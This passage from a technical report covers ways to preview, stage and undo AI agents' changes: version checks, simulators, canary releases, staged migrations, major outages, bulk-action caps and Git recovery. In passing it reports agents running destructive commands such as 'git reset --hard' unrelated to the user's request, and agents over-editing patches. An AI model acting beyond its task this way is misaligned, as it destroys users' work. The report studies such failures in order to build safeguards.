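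Rolling back a database transaction can also leave traces. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the built-in counters that number new records keep their new values after a rollback. A resulting gap in the shop's invoice numbers would be minor, but if a program sends an email during the transaction, the customer still receives it after the rollback.

### Saved plans and version checks

Someone may change the system between the preview and the action. HashiCorp warns of this for speculative plans (plans not saved for later execution) and advises rechecking the final plan before applying it.

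Saving the plan narrows the gap between the preview and what runs. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that applying a saved plan performs only the changes listed in it, so the reviewer's approval covers what runs. Terraform also rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since. This check catches changes a colleague has made with Terraform in the meantime, but misses changes made through Amazon's website, because those don't update the state file. The saved plan also needs protection, because it stores any passwords in the configuration as readable text.

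For a single object, a version check can catch changes made between the dry run and the real update. Kubernetes gives every object a resource version, which changes whenever the object does. When a client sends an update, it can include the version it read earlier, and the server rejects the update if the stored version is different.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested how well such checks protect agents' changes. For 16 operations, such as approving a data snapshot for use or revoking someone's access, they had a second writer change the data just before the agent's write. Some changes made the agent's action unsafe, for example because the snapshot had failed validation. Others, such as an update to an audit field, were harmless.

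Checking in a separate step before writing gave no protection when a second writer acted between the two steps. Unsafe writes occurred in 45.5 percent of the trials, the same as with no check. When the database compared versions as part of the write, it blocked every unsafe write, but it also blocked 80 percent of the agent's writes after harmless changes. Checking the conditions that matter instead, such as whether the snapshot is still valid, blocked none of those writes and was equally safe against the hazards it covered. It missed all five extra hazards that the researchers had left out of its conditions.

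The version number should come from the program that runs the agent, not from the model. When the model supplied it, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes. Nearly all of these came from one small model, Phi-4-mini. In 43.7 percent of its proposals, it gave a different version number from the one it had read. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the database accepted the write.

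An edit to a file can include its own version check. Althoubi applied edits to files whose contents had shifted by one line since the agent read them. Edits that specified line numbers silently corrupted 99.1 percent of the files. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace either matched it or failed with an error the agent could act on.

### Language models as simulators

When a tool has no dry run, a language model can predict how it would respond. Ruan and colleagues did this in 2023 with ToolEmu, which used GPT-4 to simulate the responses of 36 tools so that researchers could test agents on dangerous tasks without building the tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 percent of the failures ToolEmu found would also occur in the real world. ToolEmu was meant for testing agents in advance, but the same method can preview a live call.

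*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) later compared simulated responses with real ones, scoring GPT-4o's imitations of web services from 0 to 100 for similarity in meaning. In one pair of test sets, the score was 63 for requests that had succeeded and 36 for requests that had failed. The low score for failed requests is a serious weakness in a preview, which is most useful when a call is about to go wrong. Similarity is also a lenient measure, since "deleted 3 rows" and "deleted 3,000 rows" differ only in the number.

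A simulator may be wrong because it lacks the starting state. *MCP-Persona* (2026) removed this source of error by rebuilding the exact state before each of 50 recorded interactions with Lark, a workplace app. Its simulated tools, written as ordinary code, scored roughly three times as high on text similarity as a baseline that tended to return generic error messages. But someone has to write that code for each tool, and a live preview would need the real starting state every time.

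In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) made a larger comparison between simulators' predictions and 2,170 real responses from terminals, web searches, phone apps and other environments. Another model rated each prediction against the real response. The best simulator, which the team had trained for the purpose, averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The team's simulator scored 68.5 on programming tasks but only 37.8 on web search, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five rated qualities.

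These scores may overstate how well the simulators would preview a deletion. The judge accepted any plausible value for content that existed before the run, such as the text of an older file, but the effect of a deletion depends on what that content actually is. Newer models may predict better, but a model cannot reliably predict the contents of a table it has not read.

An imperfect prediction might still be useful as a warning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested a gate that blocked an action and prompted the agent to revise it whenever a model predicted a safety problem. In simulated digital workflows, safety scores rose for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but the runs processed about six times as much text, and one agent's task-completion score fell by 8.4 points. In simulated household tasks,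 safety improved for some agents and worsened for others.

The gains may not come from accurate predictions. Inverting the predictions for one agent raised its safety score further, from 85.1 to 90.1, but cut its completion score from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. Running each action in an isolated copy instead of predicting its result did not help either; the safety score was 84.7. Even an accurate preview of one step does not prevent a violation several steps later.

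### How often agents preview their actions

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often agents use dry runs unprompted, or of how many mistakes those runs catch. *SREGym* (2026), which tests agents on repairing live Kubernetes systems, reports that they ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before first attempting a repair. These commands inspect the system but don't preview the effects of a change. STRATUS, one of the agents tested, dry-runs commands where it can, because its designers built in that step.

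The closest substitute for direct evidence on dry runs is research on simulators that agents can choose to use. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an accurate simulator, a clone of the environment, for games and simulated robot tasks. They told the models about it and showed them examples. GPT-5 used it at least once in 21 percent of tasks, and the other models ranged from 7 percent to nearly 100 percent. GPT-5's success rate barely changed, from 47 to 48 percent. Llama-4-Maverick, which used the simulator most often, dropped from 35 to 27 percent. Average success fell further when the researchers required a simulation before each action. After simulating, models often replanned repeatedly without making progress. These models are no longer current, and tasks such as pushing boxes in a puzzle are a weak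 proxy for changing a database.

Zhao and colleagues let more recent agents ask for a prediction. The agents asked in 25 to 47 percent of cases in digital workflows and in 0 to 16 percent in household tasks. In the digital workflows, they usually changed their action after asking, but safety improved in at most 20 percent of the cases assessed.

An optional preview is therefore a weak safeguard. Where a tool has a real dry run, the program that runs the agent can call it before every change, whether or not the agent would have asked for it, and apply a fixed rule to the result, such as the one for database deletions.

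## Canaries: trying a change on a small part first

Some faults appear only when real users use the changed system, so a dry run cannot reveal them. A canary release applies the change to a small part of the live system and compares that part with the rest before extending the change. The name comes from the caged birds that miners took underground because gas overcame the birds first. Most of the method comes from companies that release new software many times a day, and much of it also applies to agents.

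### A canary release step by step

Engineers first choose how much traffic to send to the new version. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its 2018 *Site Reliability Workbook*, gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20 percent of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5 percent of traffic, 1 percent of all requests fail.

They also need something to compare the canary with. Yesterday's figures are a poor choice because people use a service differently on a Sunday than on a Monday. The servers already running the old version are a better choice, but a program that has run for days has stored many recent results and may respond faster than one that has just started. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, part of the documentation for a release tool, recommends starting fresh copies of the old version alongside the canary, in the same number and with the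 same traffic. Netflix's slides from QCon New York (2015), a software conference, show this setup, with 88 servers running the old version as usual, six more running it as a control group, and six running the new version.

Google advises using no more than about a dozen measures, starting with those that best reflect users' problems, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a weaker choice because it can rise without harming users, and engineers tend to ignore a canary that raises such false alarms. The monitoring system must also report the canary and the control separately. In Google's example, a chart of the whole service would show a failure rate of 1 percent, which might be mistaken for normal variation.

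The canary then has to run long enough to receive a realistic variety of requests, preferably at a busy time, because performance faults often appear only under heavy load. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 readings per measure, which takes 50 minutes at one reading a minute. In an example from Argo Rollouts' *Kayenta*, canary and control run side by side for an hour. Each reading should also cover a period no longer than the canary itself, because a 30-minute canary judged on errors per hour can fail due to an incident that ended before the canary started.

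The program Kayenta automates the comparison. *Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, announced it in 2018 as a joint project of Google and Netflix, based on Netflix's internal system. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, Kayenta applies a Mann-Whitney U test to each measure. The test ranks the readings from both groups together and checks whether one group's readings rank higher than chance would explain. Kayenta then labels the measure "pass", "high" or "low". The overall score is the percentage of measures that pass, and the team decides in advance what score is good enough.

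A score like this can hide the failure that matters most. If the tenth measure is the number of lost orders, a canary could score 90 percent and still be losing many orders. Spinnaker suggests putting an important measure in its own group, so that the whole group fails if that measure fails. Teams can also require data for a measure, since a canary that crashes immediately may send none.

If the canary passes, a larger share of traffic receives the change, and the comparison starts again. Google recommends judging the first, smallest stage on obvious signs such as crashes, and leaving subtler measures to the larger stages. If the canary fails, the release system can send its traffic back to the old version without waiting for a person. Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, has such a system, called health-mediated deployment. Each team sets limits,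 such as fewer than 0.1 percent of requests ending in a server error, and the system continues, pauses or reverts the release accordingly. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes how Cloudflare also runs data from past incidents through the system to see how quickly it would have reacted.

There is little public data on how many incidents canaries prevent. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley, 2019) reports that the navigation company Waze estimated canaries could prevent a quarter of its incidents. That is a useful share, but the other three quarters would need other safeguards.

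### How many requests a canary needs

Suppose 0.1 percent of requests normally fail, and a new version raises this to 0.5 percent. The number of requests that each group needs is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₂ = 0.005. The 1.96 stands for a significance level of 5 percent, which means that two equally good versions will look different in one comparison out of 20. The 0.84 stands for a power of 80 percent, which means that the comparison will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The answer is about 2,900 requests per group. The control group would have about three failures and the canary about 15, and with numbers this small the formula is only a guide.

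At 1,000 requests a second, a canary with 1 percent of the traffic receives 2,900 requests in about five minutes, and the fault causes about 12 extra failures. If all the traffic had gone to the new version and the engineers had taken the same five minutes to notice, the fault would have caused about 1,170 extra failures.

Doubling the canary's share would halve the wait but leave the 12 failures unchanged, because the comparison needs the same number of requests. A small share helps most when the delay doesn't depend on the number of requests. If the monitoring system takes a minute to react and the new version fails every request, a 1 percent canary fails 600 requests in that minute and a full release fails 60,000.

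Choosing the size of a canary is harder for small services. With one request a second, a 1 percent canary would need more than three days to collect 2,900 requests. Splitting the traffic evenly between the two versions would take under two hours but expose half the users to the fault. Smaller faults also take far more data to detect, with about 23,500 requests needed in each group to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

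Testing more measures also makes a false alarm more likely. If a team tests ten independent measures at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Checking every minute and stopping at the first significant difference raises the chance as well, unless the team uses a sequential test, which corrects for repeated checks.

Some serious faults are too rare to shift an average, such as a crash that only one unusual kind of order triggers. If a fault affects a random fraction *q* of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. For a fault that affects one in 10,000 requests, it takes about 30,000 requests, or 50 minutes in the 1 percent canary above, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Seeing it helps only if someone treats a single crash as a reason to stop.

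### What a canary can miss

A canary reveals harm only in what the team measures. Suppose the online shop's agent had applied its mistaken refund formula to 5 percent of visitors. The website's error rate would not have changed, because the site would have calculated the wrong amounts without a technical fault. The team would have caught the mistake by tracking the average refund on unopened goods.

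A canary trial can end before a slow fault appears. A program that gradually uses up memory may run for days before it crashes, but a team that releases a new version every day can't run each canary for a week. The team could let several canaries overlap, though Google advises against this because their effects become hard to separate.

The people in the canary may also differ from everyone else. Companies often start with employees and non-paying users, since mistakes there do less harm. If those users never use the broken feature, the canary will pass.

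The canary and control groups often share a database. If the new version's queries slow the database down, both groups get slower and the difference between them stays small, so comparing them may not reveal the problem. Google therefore recommends also setting absolute limits, such as a maximum response time.

Reverting the program also leaves the data the canary wrote in place. If the new version stored orders in a format the old version cannot read, going back to the old version makes things worse.

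### Changing a database in stages

Engineers deal with this by keeping the old and new versions compatible throughout the change. Suppose the shop records refunds in a column called `amount`, in euros, and wants to replace it with `amount_cents`, a whole number. If an agent converts and renames the column in one step, every server running the old program starts to fail. Trying the new program on a few servers first would not help, because all the servers use the same database. The safer sequence, often called expand and contract, has six steps:

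1. Add `amount_cents` and allow it to be empty. The old program ignores it.
2. Release a version of the program that writes both columns but still reads `amount`.
3. Once every server runs that version, fill in `amount_cents` for older refunds and check that the two columns agree.
4. Release a version that reads `amount_cents` but still writes both columns.
5. Allow `amount` to be empty, then release a version that no longer uses it.
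6. After a waiting period, delete `amount`.

Each program release can have its own canary. If the canary in step 4 goes badly, the previous version can still find every refund in `amount`. Starting step 3 while some servers still run the oldest version would leave gaps, because those servers write only to the old column.

Rolling back is harder after step 5. The version from step 4 still works, but any version that reads `amount` would miss the newest refunds until someone filled in `amount` for them. The shop could recalculate `amount` from the cents even after deleting it. If the conversion had discarded information, for instance by rounding, the shop would need a backup.

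The sequence can take days, and a single command appears to do the same job, so an agent told to rename a column may well choose the command. The shop can prevent this by denying the agent permission to rename or delete columns and giving it a tool that performs one step at a time.

### Changes released everywhere at once

Three large outages began with changes that skipped these stages. In each case the company already released its software in stages but sent some configuration or data to every machine at once.

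CrowdStrike's security program, called a sensor, runs on customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The files that the sensor used to recognise new attacks did not go through these stages. CrowdStrike released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, and Windows computers that received it began to crash.

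CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the sensor. The definition for this type of file had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and the earlier files, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The new file did need it, so the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

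CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others, many of which crashed at every start until someone deleted the file by hand. Ten days later, about 99 percent of sensors were back online.

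A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault, because the crashes followed soon after delivery. Even one in 10,000 of the affected computers would have meant 850 crashes, more than enough to notice. CrowdStrike has since introduced canary tests for these files, followed by release to successively larger groups with a waiting period after each.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a change to database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). The change made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a data file that the company's network uses to recognise automated visitors. The query produced a new version of the file every five minutes, and every machine in the network received it. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic, and the software failed. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic did not flow normally again until 14:30.

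Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. But whenever the query ran on an updated part, the bad file went to the whole network. When it ran on a part that hadn't been updated, a good file followed and the network recovered. The alternation confused the engineers, who at first suspected an attack. Staging a change offers little protection if its output goes everywhere, so engineers need to stage the output too.

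Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 started with a staged release. The company was gradually increasing the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. Engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off, using a system that reaches every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered an error that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) estimates that the affected customers accounted for 28 percent of its web traffic. The outage lasted about 25 minutes.

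Switching something off is also a change, even if it seems safer than adding something. Cloudflare had used the same off switch many times, but never on this type of rule. The fault affected only customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's proxy software and a particular set of firewall rules, so even a canary would have missed it unless it included some of them.

Both companies used the fast route because attackers move quickly and defences have to keep up. But in *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published that December, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes were rarely necessary and promised to stage configuration in the same way as software by the end of March 2026. It declared the programme complete on 1 May 2026. A new component called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually and reverts it automatically if the measurements get worse. Cloudflare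 expects that the November file would now fail before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic.

Cloudflare writes that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer take effect instantly, which leaves exceptions. Teams also decide which kinds of configuration go through Snapstone, so a kind whose risk nobody has recognised could still bypass it.

The same gap matters for agents because much of what they change is settings and data. Canary tools can handle both. Spinnaker's *Canary Overview* lists configuration changes among their uses. Netflix tests new catalogue data on permanent canary servers with real traffic, according to sysdesign-wiki's *The Data Canary* (2026), a third-party summary.

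### Bulk actions: one item first

Cloudflare had another outage in February 2026, before it finished the programme. An agent could cause a very similar failure with a bulk deletion. Some customers use their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, on Cloudflare's network. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated job meant to remove prefixes awaiting deletion. Its request included the filter `pending_delete` but gave it no value. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every prefix, and the job began to delete them all.

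Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, points out that the job did include a filter, but in a form that the server did not recognise. He had first taken the incident for the familiar database accident in which someone leaves out the condition that limits a command to certain rows. Cloudflare's tests had not covered a job that changed customers' data without their input, and the simulated data in its test environment was not realistic enough to expose the problem.

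The job ran for 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Because it worked through the list gradually, it had withdrawn only about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes by then. Many customers could restore their own prefixes from a control panel, but about 300 prefixes had also lost their service settings, and engineers did not finish restoring those until 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the deletions began.

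If the job had removed one prefix and then waited for someone to confirm that the customer had requested it, the mistake would probably have affected only one customer. The same approach suits an agent that has to change many records, machines or customer accounts. The agent changes one and waits for a check before continuing with ten, then a hundred, then the rest. If the shop's agent had issued one of its three refunds and waited for a check, the other two customers would have received the right amount.

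The check must not depend on the agent's understanding of the task. The shop's agent had misread the manager's request, so it would have approved a refund that was 10 percent too low. A person could compare the refund with the original request, or a fixed rule could compare it with the price paid.

Testing one item is enough when the mistake affects every item. If only one in 20 of the selected rows is wrong, testing a single random row has a 5 percent chance of revealing the problem, and a 95 percent chance requires 59 rows. The sample should be random because the first rows in a table are often the oldest and may not resemble the rest.

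A cap on the number of actions per period limits the damage when the first check misses something. The maximum number of harmful actions is the cap multiplied by the time it takes to notice and stop the agent. Cloudflare's job withdrew about 1,100 prefixes in 50 minutes, or about 22 a minute. A cap of one a minute would have limited the total to 50. Tuber and Trumic announced a "circuit breaker" of this type, which would stop changes that are too fast or too broad.

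The cap has to count affected records, not tool calls, because one database command can delete a million rows. It also has to cover all the agents working on the same system, or ten agents in parallel could do ten times the damage. The cap slows down correct work too. At one deletion a minute, 1,000 legitimate deletions would take almost 17 hours, so it makes sense to raise the cap after each successful check.

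The program that runs the agent should enforce both the cap and the waiting time. Otherwise, a fast agent could finish the whole job before a five-minute canary produced any result.

### Trying a new version of the agent

A new model, a reworded instruction or a changed tool description can alter how an agent handles every task. The company running the agent can treat such a change as a release, sending a small share of tasks to the new version and comparing its results with the old version's over the same period. Useful measures include how often people undo the agent's work, how often they refuse its requests for approval, and how many records it deletes per task.

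Agents handle far fewer tasks than a website handles requests, so the comparison takes longer. Suppose people have to correct 2 percent of the old version's tasks and 4 percent of the new version's. With the same significance and power as before, each version needs about 1,100 tasks. If the company has 1,000 tasks a day and sends 5 percent of them to the new version, the comparison takes over three weeks. An even split takes a little more than two days but exposes half the tasks to the new version.

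A canary is unlikely to catch rare disasters. The company would need to run 30,000 tasks, which would take about 20 months at 50 a day, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a mistake that occurs in one task out of 10,000. To contain that risk, it has to limit what the agent can delete or spend, whichever version is running.

As Google advises for long-running jobs, a single version should carry out each task from beginning to end, and the trial should last at least as long as the longest task. If both versions share a memory, the old one may act on notes that the new one wrote, which makes the two harder to compare.

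Google also describes a method called teeing, which sends a copy of real traffic to the new version and discards its responses. An agent may already have acted through its tools by the time its response is discarded. The new version of the shop's agent would issue every refund again unless its refund tool were simulated.

### Actions with no small part

A canary cannot fully test a single payment. Sending one cent first can confirm that the account number works, but not that 9,000 euros is the right amount. Likewise, deleting a few rows first from a company's only customer database does not show whether anyone still needs the rest.

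Sometimes a partial change is dangerous. If a password has leaked, the company has to revoke it everywhere at once, since an attacker needs only one server that still accepts it. Emailing confidential information to one outsider as a trial is already a leak. In such cases the action has to be checked beforehand, through a preview or a person's approval.

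## Patches and version control: reverting changes to files

When a mistake gets past the previews and trials, someone has to undo it. This is easiest for text files such as program code and settings, because programmers have kept histories of them for decades. Most programmers now use Git, and so do coding agents.

### Patches, commits, branches and working copies

A patch lists the lines that a change removes and adds. The shop agent's mistaken edit to the refund file might look like this:

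```
-refund = price
+refund = 0.9 * price
```

Swapping the signs gives the reverse patch, which undoes the edit. A full patch also names the file and includes a few unchanged lines around the edit, which help Git find the right place if the line numbers have shifted.

A commit is a saved version of all the files that Git tracks, with its author, a message and a link to the previous commit. The difference between two neighbouring commits is a patch. A branch is a named sequence of commits. If an agent works on its own branch, its commits do not affect the shop's main branch until someone merges them.

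People and agents edit the working copy, an ordinary folder of files, and then commit the result. Git can give an agent a separate working copy, called a worktree, with its own branch. If the attempt fails, the shop deletes both. However, all worktrees share one repository, the store that holds the commits and branches, so the agent can still rewrite other branches. A full clone of the repository prevents this if the agent has no permission to send changes to the original. Neither arrangement separates the agent from the shop's database or other services.

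### Revert, reset and restore

Suppose the shop's main branch ends with these commits:

```
A  last correct version
B  agent: cut refunds
C  colleague: correct tax rate
```

B and C changed different parts of the same file. Three Git commands can bring back the old refund formula, but only `git revert` keeps the colleague's correction.

| Command | What it does | Tax correction |
|---|---|---|
| `git revert B` | Applies B's reverse patch and saves the result as a new commit | Kept |
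| `git reset --hard A` | Moves the branch back to A and overwrites the working files | Lost from the branch and the file |
| `git restore --source=A refunds.txt` | Copies the file from A into the working copy | Lost from the file, but still in the history |

Reverting suits shared work because it corrects a mistake with a new commit, which colleagues receive in the usual way. The mistake stays in the history and the correction follows it, much like a compensating entry in Gray's bookkeeping.

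Resetting suits commits that nobody else has received. If colleagues already have B and C, their copies no longer match the shortened branch. The server normally rejects the shortened branch unless someone forces the update, which can also delete commits that other people have sent in the meantime. `git reset --soft` moves the branch but leaves the files unchanged.

Restoring works on files instead of branches. It is most useful before the agent has committed anything, since `git restore refunds.txt` discards recent edits to that file. This includes any edits made by others.

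These commands affect only the repository and the working copy. If B contained a password, anyone with the history can still read it after a revert, so the shop has to change the password. The website also keeps using the wrong formula until it loads the corrected file.

### Single-purpose commits

A revert undoes a whole commit. If the agent cuts the refunds, renames a function in twelve files and adds a test, all in one commit, then reverting it to restore the refund rule also undoes the rename. Any code that colleagues have since written with the new name stops working. If the agent had put each change in its own commit, the shop could revert the refund change and keep the others.

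Small commits also make a mistake easier to find. The command `git bisect` searches the history by repeatedly testing the commit halfway between a good version and a bad one, so it needs about ten tests to find the faulty commit among 1,000. If that commit contains 40 unrelated edits, most of the work of finding the faulty edit remains.

Coding agents often return all their work as one patch. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether agents could split such a patch into separate commits. The study took 800 sequences of consecutive commits from ten Python projects, combined each sequence into one patch and asked agents to split it again. Splitting by file would not have been enough, because in 35 percent of the cases at least one file contained edits from different commits, and about 60 percent of the original commits covered several files.

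Nearly all of the resulting sequences could be applied in order without conflicts. But the four agents' groupings only partly matched the developers' commits, scoring from 0.29 to 0.46 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match. The agents tended to group unrelated edits in the same file and to separate supporting edits, such as tests, from the change they belonged to. A score below 1 is not always an error, because developers can reasonably disagree about where to divide a change. The best agent used GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. The experiment also did not test the obvious alternative of having the agent commit each change as it finishes it.

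Agents' patches are larger than people's. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 successful patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally did the task. Most of the extra edits were tests and documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. To find unneeded code, the researchers reverted each block of changed lines separately and reran the task's tests. On average, 11 percent of an agent's code blocks were unneeded, slightly less than in the developers' own patches, though a more thorough check found that the agents' share was larger. Most of the unneeded blocks changed what the program did, so a reviewer can't ignore them.

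### What Git does not protect

Git can return only to what someone has committed, which leaves several kinds of loss:

- **Untracked files.** A new file is outside Git until someone adds it. If an agent deletes it first, Git has no copy.
- **Ignored files.** Projects tell Git to skip certain files, typically passwords, local databases and large data sets. These are often the hardest to recreate. The command `git clean -fdx` deletes them along with the untracked files.
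- **Uncommitted edits.** `git reset --hard` and `git restore` overwrite them without asking.
- **The history itself.** An agent with ordinary access can amend commits, delete branches or remove the whole repository folder.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) documents a case of the third kind of loss. An agent ran `git reset --hard` after a stopped rebase (an operation that moves commits onto a new starting point) and wiped out uncommitted notes. The remedy was a guard program that runs before each tool call. In *AgentLens* (2026), a set of reviewed coding sessions, some agents ran risky commands, including `git reset --hard`, that had nothing to do with the user's request. In the tests of *Git-Assistant* (2026), language models often tried to switch branches or merge while uncommitted edits were in the way, and sometimes used command options that don't exist. Git usually refuses such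 commands, which is harmless unless the agent then tries to force them.

Committing everything before the agent starts protects tracked files and any new files that the commit includes. Ignored files need an ordinary backup. If the agent rewrites history, a person can often recover lost commits from Git's local log of where each branch has pointed. By default, log entries for commits that no branch contains expire after about 30 days, and the log disappears if the agent deletes the repository. A copy on a server that rejects forced updates is safer, provided the agent cannot change that rule.

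Even a complete set of commits covers only files. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that agents also install packages, fill databases and start services, and that a Git patch records none of these changes.

### Automatic checkpoints in coding agents

Several coding agents automatically save copies of files so that users can undo uncommitted changes. According to Anthropic, its agent Claude Code creates a checkpoint for each prompt the user sends. It keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. The user can go back to an earlier prompt and restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring the files deletes those the agent has since created and reverts those it modified.

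One prompt can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so a checkpoint per prompt is coarse. If call 180 ruins a file that the agent had improved in the previous 179, restoring the checkpoint also discards those improvements.

The checkpoints also have gaps:

- **Shell commands.** Claude Code tracks only changes made with its own editing tools. If it deletes a file with the shell command `rm`, rewinding normally does not bring the file back. Anthropic's guide for developers notes an exception for files that the editing tools had also changed during the main conversation.
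- **Subagents.** These are helper agents that the main agent starts. Rewinding does not restore most of their edits.
- **Outside edits.** Changes by the user or by another session are usually not saved.
- **Linked files.** Rewinding skips symbolic and hard links, which let one file appear in several places. Versions before 2.1.216 wrote through these links, so a rewind could alter files elsewhere.

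Anthropic advises users to keep using version control for permanent history.

Two other agents, Cline and Hermes, instead save the project's files in a hidden Git repository that each keeps separate from the user's own (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Safe to Resume?*).

| | Claude Code | Cline | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it saves | At each prompt | After file edits and terminal commands | Before file edits and terminal commands it recognises as destructive, at most once per folder in each turn |
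| What it saves | Files changed by its editing tools | All files in the project folder, even those the user's repository does not track | Project files up to 10 MB each |
| Default limit | 100 checkpoints per session, about 30 days | None | 20 checkpoints per project, 500 MB in total |
| What it restores | Files, conversation or both | Files, task history or both | Files, plus the latest turn of the conversation |

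Cline's approach covers the most. If a terminal command deletes an untracked file, an earlier snapshot should still contain it. Hermes can preserve the file only if the user has already turned on checkpoints and Hermes detects that the command is destructive, which is difficult when the deletion happens inside a script. Neither agent's checkpoints include running programs or files outside the project.

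Restoring files without also restoring the conversation leaves the agent's context describing edits that no longer exist. Unless the user tells the agent about the rollback, it may build on code that is gone.

### Undoing an edit after someone else has changed the file

Restoring a copy of a file saved before an agent's edit removes the edit, but it also erases any work a colleague has done since. Comparing that copy with the current file shows the agent's changes and the colleague's together. Having a version of the file as the agent left it makes it possible to tell them apart.

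A three-way merge uses the saved copy *s*, the agent's version *s′* and the current file *b(s′)*. The program compares *s* and *b(s′)* with *s′*. Where only one of them differs from *s′*, it uses that one.

| Part of the file | Saved copy, *s* | Agent's version, *s′* | Current file, *b(s′)* | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | `refund = price` | `refund = 0.9 * price` | `refund = 0.9 * price` | `refund = price` |
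| Currency | `currency = EUR` | `currency = EUR` | `currency = EUR` | `currency = EUR` |
| Tax | `tax = 0.19` | `tax = 0.19` | `tax = 0.21` | `tax = 0.21` |

The merge restores the old formula in the refund line, where only the saved copy differs from the agent's version. It keeps the colleague's correction in the tax line, where only the current file differs. The result is *b(s)*, the file with the colleague's change and without the agent's. `git revert` performs the same kind of merge, using the agent's commit as the middle version.

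Suppose the colleague had noticed the refund line and changed it to `0.95 * price`. All three versions of the line would differ, and no rule could determine which one the shop wants. Git would report a conflict and leave the decision to a person. It also reports a conflict when the two edits are on adjoining lines.

An agent could try to resolve the conflict itself. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) tested language models on 7,938 conflicts from real projects, and the best models matched the developers' resolution in fewer than 60 percent of cases. The commercial models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old, so current models may do better.

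A merge without conflicts can still be wrong. If the colleague had added a sentence elsewhere in the file telling customers about a 10 percent deduction, the merge would restore the full refund and keep that sentence. Git compares lines of text, not their meaning, so someone should run the tests or read the result.

### Testing the recovery methods

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole saved copy, the second restored it only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit, and the third used a three-way merge. They tried each on four small files that differed in character set and line endings.

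All three methods worked when nobody had edited the file afterwards. When someone had, restoring the whole copy always erased the later edit. The guard deferred in all eight cases, which saved the later work but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. The merge removed the mistake and kept the later edit in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs, and deferred in the four where they were on the same line.

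They also tested Git through a tool server, using a soft reset to the previous commit to undo an agent's commit. This worked in the ordinary case but failed in two others.

In one case, the agent's commit had completed a merge of two branches. The reset restored the branch, the files and the staged changes, but not Git's markers for a merge in progress. If the agent then committed again, Git would record an ordinary commit with no link to the merged branch. Merging the same branch later could then bring back conflicts that someone had already resolved.

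In the other case, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's. The undo command used `HEAD~1`, the commit before the latest. The latest commit was now the colleague's, so the reset removed it from the branch and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file survived on disk because the reset was soft. A hard reset would have removed the file too. When a guard first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest, it deferred the undo, and the colleague's commit survived.

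Identifying a commit by its position causes the fault, because the position changes whenever someone else commits. An agent should instead record the identifier that Git gives its commit and pass that to `git revert`. The same principle works in a database. Waghmare and Sufi reversed an update only if the row still held the agent's value. When another writer had changed the row, the condition matched no rows, so the newer value was kept.

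The edits in these tests happened one after another, so the results do not cover cases where a colleague saves a file between the guard's check and the restoration. To be safe, the check and the restoration have to be a single step, as with the version checks before a write.

### How often people revert agents' changes

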